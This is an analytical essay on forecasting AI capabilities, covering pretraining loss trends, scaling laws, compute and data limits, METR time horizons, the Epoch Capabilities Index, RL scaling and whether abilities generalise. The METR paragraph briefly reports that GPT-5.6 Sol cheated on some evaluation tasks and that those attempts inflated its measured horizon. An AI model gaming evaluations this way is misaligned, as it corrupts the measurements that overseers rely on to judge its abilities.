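### Competing explanations

One explanation of OpenAI's bend is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed up pretraining. If so, the fast rate should last, or increase as the systems improve.

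Another possible explanation is a backlog of research improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years. Once its engineers solved the problem, they could apply the accumulated improvements and use the larger computers that had become available. The timing fits, since gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

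The flat stretch before the bend is real enough for this purpose. thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If we spread the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra evenly over the two and a half years between them, the loss falls by about 0.057 a year, which is under three times the old rate and far below 0.156 a year.

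Anthropic's curve supports the backlog explanation. Its loss had kept falling before 2026, so the company had less to catch up on, and we would expect a weaker bend. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, Anthropic's bend should be closer to OpenAI's, since Anthropic also relies heavily on AI to write its code. Techkoll reports that METR also suggested that part of the difference comes from OpenAI's flat period. The recent drop in loss for Anthropic's internal models suggests that AI assistance may also have contributed, and the two causes could easily operate together. Another year of loss data should help to separate them, because a backlog eventually runs out.

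The philosopher Toby Ord raised a third possibility, that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample of one company's code might happen to resemble something that only the newer models trained on. Loss on code should also fall when a developer adds more code to the training mixture, whether or not the model has improved at predicting anything else.

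Loss per token also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose a file contains 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 nats per token, or 270 nats in total. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 270 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss rises to 1.00 nats per token. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. The change came too early to cause the bend of 2026, but it could have hidden some progress in 2024, which would make the early slope too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too large.

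The training schedule can also affect the measured loss, which falls when developers make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of pretraining, as they normally do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could handle this stage differently and report a worse loss without weakening the model it releases. He was explaining why loss would make a poor legal limit, but a schedule change that wasn't meant to manipulate the loss would distort a historical record of losses in the same way.

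An artefact alone probably doesn't explain so large a fall, especially since Anthropic's internal models also improved quickly on other data. The backlog explains more of the evidence than either alternative. A factor of seven is best treated as an upper-end estimate of the speed-up, since the flat period and the possible token problem both inflate it.

### Why dates do not test the law

Whichever explanation is right, neither company's graph tests a scaling law, because both plot loss against dates instead of weights, data or compute. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which neither company has provided.

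Suppose a developer starts at Chinchilla's scale, follows the re-fitted law and uses five times as much compute each year. The gap above the irreducible loss falls from 0.157 to 0.118, then 0.088, then 0.066. The yearly improvements are 0.039, 0.029 and 0.022, so the loss falls by less each year even though compute grows at a steady rate. An acceleration like OpenAI's means that compute grew unusually fast, the training recipe improved or the measurement changed. None of these would refute the law, because it assumes a fixed recipe and doesn't include time as a variable.

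A pause would not refute it either. In late November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks so that staff could work on security and alignment. On a graph of progress over time, that delay will look like a slowdown.

The missing value of E, the irreducible loss, also makes it hard to estimate how much more compute a fall in loss took. Loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If E were 0.5, the loss above E would have shrunk from 0.404 to 0.261, which takes about 12 times the compute using the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla re-fit. If E were 0.7, it would have shrunk from 0.204 to 0.061, which takes about 870 times the compute. Both values of E are invented, but nothing OpenAI has published rules out either.

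A proper test keeps the training recipe fixed and varies the compute. Magic, a company that develops coding models, did this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained four models with one recipe, using roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and measured their loss in bits per byte, which avoids the problem with tokens. On private code, the losses were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194.

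The improvements were therefore 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. A law with a floor implies shrinking gains, but the second drop in gains was much larger than the first, partly because the middle step was closer to fourteenfold than tenfold. The last step also brought the smallest improvement on research papers and on worked mathematical problems. Four points are too few to show whether the recipe is approaching its floor or the largest run fell short of what the recipe could do. They are still a more direct test of scaling than either of the leading companies' records.

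### Data and compute

Developers can follow the curve only while the inputs last. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human-written text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on good text more than once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the open-weight models that Magic examined, trained on 33 trillion tokens, so a tenfold increase would use roughly the whole stock.

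How soon that matters depends on how much text developers use per weight. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion weights, and training it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on far more text per weight than that, and will run out of text sooner as a result. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses about 49 billion weights for each token, was trained on nearly 700 tokens for each of those weights.

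Training on the entire supply of text, 300 trillion tokens, would reduce the data term B/D^b to only about 0.01 nats on the re-fit and 0.04 on the original. But the formula treats all text as one supply, so it doesn't account for shortages of particular kinds of text, such as full records of how a research project went wrong and recovered, which people seldom write down.

Chips and electricity set a different limit. In 2025 a commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected single companies to have data-centre campuses of 1 gigawatt by 2026 and of 5 gigawatts some time between 2028 and 2031. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, counting cooling, and does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's GB200 generation can manage, then

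number of chips = 5 × 10⁹ watts / 2,000 watts = 2.5 million

operations in 100 days = 2.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁸

Epoch AI made a larger estimate in 2024. It judged that power supplies would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, given better chips and the possibility of spreading the work over several sites.

Current runs are far smaller than this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed, on the day the company published its loss curve, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. A 5-gigawatt campus could therefore support a run at least 200 times larger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Companies have to divide their chips among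 these uses, so the largest possible pretraining run may never be the best way to use them.

### Money and efficiency

The same commenter put the cost of a 5-gigawatt campus at about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. Running the campus for 100 days takes 12 terawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost under $1 billion at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. The harder part is building and connecting a power supply of that size.

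Under the re-fitted law, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would shrink the gap above the irreducible loss from 0.157 nats, at Chinchilla's scale, to about 0.024. A campus five times larger would cost about $1 trillion at the same prices, and a run on it would lower the loss by another 0.006. For someone who doubts that the last fractions of a nat contain anything special, such a small gain is a strong reason to expect spending to stop. If Branwen is right that the last bits are the deepest, that gain might still matter a great deal, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which view is right.

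All these figures assume the methods of 2022. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. Some recent gains are much larger. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $500,000. Its engineers did this by making tens of changes to the design, training procedure and data. To test each candidate change, they trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept the change if the fitted curve suggested it would help at large scale.

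Such gains vary with the kind of text. Compared with four open-weight models, Magic's recipe was 62 to 120 times more efficient on computer science papers but only 12 to 22 times more efficient on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately gives low priority to subjects such as local news and facts about famous people. An efficiency gain measured on one kind of text may therefore partly reflect a choice about what the model should be good at, which is another reason for caution about a record based only on code.

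Kaplan relies most on efficiency. According to 机器之心, he argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. If so, limits on chips and power would constrain training much later than the scaling law with fixed constants suggests.

But improvements of this kind change the curve's constants rather than move a model along it. A better design might lower A and B without changing the floor, so that reaching the same loss takes less compute. Better data or a different architecture might lower the floor too. Researchers can estimate the new floor only after training several models with the new recipe, so past fits offer little guidance about it.

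This matters for the strong scaling claim, under which each halving of the gap still requires fifty times as much compute. The moderate claim allows changes like those that OpenAI apparently accumulated over two years and the dozens that Magic's engineers made. The fall in loss during 2026 is good evidence that such changes still work. It is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how much of the fall came from scale.

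## From lower loss to new abilities

Even if we knew exactly what loss next year's models would reach, we would not know what they could do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, but an ability depends on getting particular tokens right, often many of them in a row.

### Sudden jumps and harsh scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks that small language models failed and larger ones suddenly could do, and called these abilities emergent. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10²³ operations. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted failure in both cases.

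Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produced many of these jumps. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other. When Schaeffer's team instead measured how many tokens separated GPT-3's arithmetic answers from the correct ones, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly harsh scoring rule.

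A task with many steps has the same effect. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and every step must be right, then

chance of success = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 77% | 7.7% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 95% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 60.6% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises success on the 50-step task from 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Each tenfold cut in the error rate also lets the model handle tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success. If the error rate per step halved every year, the length of task a model could manage would double every year.

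In real tasks, some steps can be much harder than others. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, allows for this by replacing the single p with the chance of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier ones went well. An agent that notices its mistakes can also go back and fix them, so a wrong step may slow it down without making it fail the task.

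Schaeffer's team showed that a jump in a score needn't reflect a jump in the network. The jump can still matter, because a proof with one false step is invalid, and a user who needs the whole task done cares about the score that gives no partial credit. Smooth progress on each step also doesn't help a forecaster who can't say in advance which steps a task requires. Some trends reverse. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible after being told how it turned out. Larger models did worse on this test until GPT-4, which got nearly everything right.

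### Predicting test scores

Researchers usually predict a test score by first predicting the loss from the planned compute, then predicting the score from the loss. The second prediction is much less reliable. In a 2025 study of 46 tasks, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that the expected relation between loss and score held closely for only 39 per cent of them. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely change this relation.

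One reason, as Schaeffer and another group of colleagues pointed out, is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 and no other option more than 0.25, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.4 but one of the wrong options 0.45. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.32 bits instead of 1.74, but it gets the question wrong.

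In late 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple left out the loss and fitted a power law directly from training compute to the logarithm of accuracy. They used models with up to 17 billion weights, and their fits extrapolated better than the two-stage method on several popular benchmarks. Each fit kept the ratio of text to weights fixed, which probably helped. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

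So some scores are predictable when the recipe stays the same and smaller models already solve part of the test. Neither condition held for the proofs of 2026, because the recipe had changed a great deal since the models whose results could have been used to fit a curve, and no small model had a measurable success rate at proving famous conjectures.

### METR's time horizon

Instead of predicting one test at a time, forecasters often follow a single measure that covers many. METR's time horizon rates software tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits the curve

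chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 5 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take people 1.25 hours and 20 per cent of tasks that take 20 hours.

A five-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over all its five-hour tasks to an agent. METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or higher. On the curve above, that rate corresponds to tasks of about six minutes. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

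METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It revised the test suite in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* now gives a newer rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Even people who follow the trend professionally have guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026) had called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

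The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contains few tasks that long and many of their human times are guesses. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In June it found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours and counting them as successes gave more than 270, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). METR doesn't consider the test reliable at the upper figure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

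The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. Checking this requires data that METR hasn't released.

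### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. It assumes that a model of ability C gets, on a benchmark of difficulty D, a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting program then chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model at 130 scores 12 per cent, one at 150 scores 50 per cent and one at 170 scores 88 per cent. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through others that share benchmarks with both.

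Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and estimates all other scores from a statistical fit. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90 per cent interval 159 to 166). The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of thought, and by 14 points a year after they appeared. Extending the faster trend gives about 169 for early December 2026.

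Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in METR's horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed none. Models get only five attempts at those puzzles and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch also had little data on the puzzles from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration favour programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Whether one number can represent many abilities depends on how well skills carry over between kinds of task.

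The acceleration came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, with each company speeding up once. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. A popular competing view is that coding agents caused the later speed-up by helping with research.

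### What one point is worth

Both measures put models in a sensible order, but neither shows how much better one model is than another. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, while on a logarithmic scale it is one and a quarter doublings. On the ECI, the score rose 5 points, from 150 to 155, about the same as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the first version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. No experiment could establish which of these descriptions is right, because they apply different scales to the same ordering of models.

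The sizes of the gaps between models on the ECI depend on the S-shaped curve Epoch assumes. Another S-shaped curve that fitted the scores about as well would keep the models in nearly the same order but widen some gaps and narrow others. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, and since 2024 many of these have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding them tilts the index towards what reasoning models do best, which might bend its trend even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

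METR's suite could have a similar fault, since it joins very short tasks to longer ones from another collection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

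The curves for OpenAI and Anthropic bend at different dates, which is some evidence against a measurement fault, since a fault should bend every company's curve at once. But a test that favours reasoning models would also have raised OpenAI's scores first, because OpenAI released those models first. Either way, a prediction that the ECI will reach 180 is hard to interpret, because the two models that score highest on the index did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its own employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

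### Loss and ability side by side

A rough ranking is enough to show how far loss and ability can diverge. The losses come from OpenAI's November record, and the ECI scores from Epoch's September data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version for ECI) | About 0.99 | 113 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 129 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 147 |
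| GPT-5.2 | About the same as GPT-4 | 153 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 138 |
| GPT-5.5 | About the same as GPT-4.5 | 159 |

Lorica gives index scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, slightly different from Epoch's figures, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. By either set of figures, the gain equals more than a year of progress at the faster rate. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the index rose by 27 points while the loss barely changed.

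To estimate how much progress happens without any fall in loss, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of their base models on text newer than any of them. A formula using only loss and release date explained 90 per cent of the variation in the ECI. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The results were similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text.

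That result shows that loss clearly carries information about ability, across many developers and model sizes. But the release date stands in for everything else that changed, including reinforcement learning and training aimed at the benchmarks, and scaling laws can't predict how those other factors will change next year. The relative contributions of loss and these other factors may also be different for the leading closed models.

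In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own index of capabilities rose correspondingly faster. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to plan, check and try again. Progress in using tokens raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss, and models can use tokens freely on both indices. OpenAI's models have improved through different mixes of the two kinds of progress at different times.

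Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rises by 14 points a year. Better prediction might account for 2 of those points in 2025 and 9 in 2026, with better use of tokens accounting for the rest. The loss trend would then bend sharply while the index kept rising at the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note. It could be tested by making the models answer immediately, which should leave mainly the gains from better prediction and reveal a bend in 2026. Alternatively, the indices may already bend, but their stretched scales hide it.

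Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links abilities to particular levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should come between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a post quoted by thezvi, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

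Yudkowsky's objection is a good one. OpenAI's internal model had already reached a loss of 0.732. At the fast rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower average since GPT-4o, it would take about seven and eleven months. These forecasts can be tested, but "further transformative abilities" is too vague to be proved wrong. OpenAI noticed the link between 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards, and it rests on a single match. The loss value is also specific to one company's code and tokenizer, and the models that proved theorems also had reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, neither of which lowers the base model's loss. To turn 0.68 into a prediction about abilities, OpenAI would have to list in advance tasks that a model at 0.73 fails and one at 0.68 should pass.

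### Scaling reinforcement learning

If much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, a forecast of abilities needs a scaling law for that as well. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for one. They fitted the success rate R on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

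R₀ is the rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 30 per cent, A = 60 per cent, M = 10,000 hours and B = 1, the model reaches 45 per cent after 10,000 hours. Tripling the compute adds 7.5 points, tripling it again adds 4.5, and a third tripling adds 1.9.

A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well. Some changes to the training recipe affected only how fast the model learned, while others changed the ceiling on its performance. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely raised this ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The ceiling therefore depends on the recipe, the base model and the set of problems. The middle of the curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the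 "log-linear" gains that Microsoft AI aimed for don't show that its training has no ceiling.

Researchers disagree about what the extra compute does. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models solved more problems on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, but that the base models solved at least as many when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training had made good answers more likely without adding new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that the trained model solved some problems the base model never did. If Yue's team is right about most current training, pretraining still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the loss matters more than the table of GPT models suggests.

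### Computation at answer time

Developers can also use more compute for each answer. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested an open model on a set of real programming problems. It solved 16 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts. But somebody has to pick out the correct attempt, which is again easiest for proofs and programs. A longer chain of thought also uses more compute, and lets the model build on what it has already worked out.

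When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed scores on a mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in reinforcement learning and at answer time. Toby Ord built an argument about cost on this chart in 2025:

1. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much compute at answer time, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore needs the square of the increase.
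2. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times the compute at answer time is worth about as much as 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.
3. So a step of that size through reinforcement learning alone would take about 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much of it.
4. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, which made the first large increases cheap. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another millionfold increase is out of reach.
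5. Further gains must then come mostly from compute at answer time, and users pay for that again with every answer.

The first premise is weak because it infers a general exchange rate from one chart of one model on one test. Khatri's team showed that a better training recipe can change both the slope and the ceiling of the curve. The argument also leaves out improvements to the base model. A better base model succeeds more often from the start of reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from.

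Progress since then hasn't slowed. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This rise counts against Ord's argument if it is read as predicting an early stall, but doesn't refute it, since pretraining was improving again during the same months. If METR's hypothesis is correct, OpenAI kept up its pace partly by moving back towards pretraining, which Ord thought was a cheaper way to make progress.

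Ord has also argued that the hourly cost of running some AI agents on long tasks is now close to that of employing a person. The usual reply is that the price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, a task that costs $1,000 to automate now will cost $10 in two years. High costs at the frontier would then delay the use of a new ability by a year or two without preventing it. They are a bigger obstacle to research, where developers must pay full price for abilities nobody yet knows how to provide cheaply.

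## Whether abilities generalise to new kinds of task

Forecasters can put models on a single scale of capability because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different fields (0.68), such as coding and mathematics, as for pairs from the same field (0.79).

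Larger models may acquire one broad ability that helps with everything, including tasks nobody has invented yet, or developers may be training many separate abilities at once. The strong scaling claim is much easier to believe in the first case, because separate abilities would each need their own training data.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind the pattern. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, goes roughly like this for language models:

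1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Suppose that each score is a multiple of one hidden quantity G, plus a part that belongs to that test alone.
4. Find the multiples that best reproduce the correlations.
5. If large correlations remain unexplained, add another hidden quantity and repeat.

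For model i and test j, step 3 is

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼGᵢ + eᵢⱼ

If the leftover parts e are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their λs. Three tests with λs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found such a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical sets of tests for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

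Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three, using only 29 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for stopping at step 5 as on the data. It also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has an equivalent set for AI.

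Even a very strong general factor doesn't imply a general ability. Suppose three companies' models learn mathematics, coding and law as entirely separate skills, so that training in one never helps with another. If the first company buys 10 units of training in each subject, the second 20 and the third 30, the third company's model will score highest in all three subjects and the first company's lowest. The correlations between subjects will be close to 1, and factor analysis will find a dominant G that reflects only the size of each company's budget.

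Researchers have tried to remove this effect statistically. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Developers of leading models rarely publish their sizes, so Krakauer and Zhu used release dates instead.

| Measurement | Held constant | Before | After |
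|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns: average correlation between tests | Number of weights | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer: average correlation between tests | Release date | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer: largest component's share of the variation | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu: largest factor's share of the shared variation | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Much of the pattern survives these corrections, but they can remove too little or too much. Two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from differences in training. On the other hand, if scale does produce a broad ability, holding scale constant hides that ability. Krakauer's figures also come from only 19 models.

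Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, with one underlying ability, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to invest in each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch's analysis also found a weak second component in the scores, which was high for models, mostly Anthropic's Claudes, that were good at using software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics, which is weak evidence for the contingent world.

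Factor analysis also can't detect a task that every model fails, because the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Tasks that are hard for models may not be hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues had people and models search a set of boxes for hidden tokens. People lost points mainly by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and were nearly perfect when they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared in an image, even though they had the full record of their moves.

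### Training one skill and measuring another

An experiment can be a better test of generalisation than a correlation. If researchers train a model on one skill and its other skills improve, the training budget can't explain the improvement.

In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere pretrained small models with and without computer code in the data. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and on general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, relative to training on text alone. So learning to predict programs helps with tasks other than coding, but the gains are modest.

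Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models in 2025 and found that most that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse in them.

A card game shows the same contrast on a small scale. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine four cards into the number 24, with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested it with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Before this training, the model succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15 per cent, and imitation lowered it to 3.4 per cent. Imitation had evidently made the model rely on the old card values, but the model trained by reinforcement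 still failed 85 per cent of the time.

How much reinforcement learning on one kind of task helps with others seems to depend on pretraining. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of reasoning problem. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when they were trained on another subject. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables, which are rarer in that data, unless they were trained on those tasks directly.

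Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only draws out what a base model can already do. To test this, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had already learned. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, with the output of one fed into the other, then taught the model to handle chains of three or more. The chaining skill also carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model already knew that puzzle's basic operations. Practice on single functions had no such effect.

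So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, which goes beyond drawing out answers it could already give. It works best when pretraining has taught the component skills. This supports a middle position between the deep and contingent worlds. However, all these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and nearly all measured transfer to tasks that also have definite answers.

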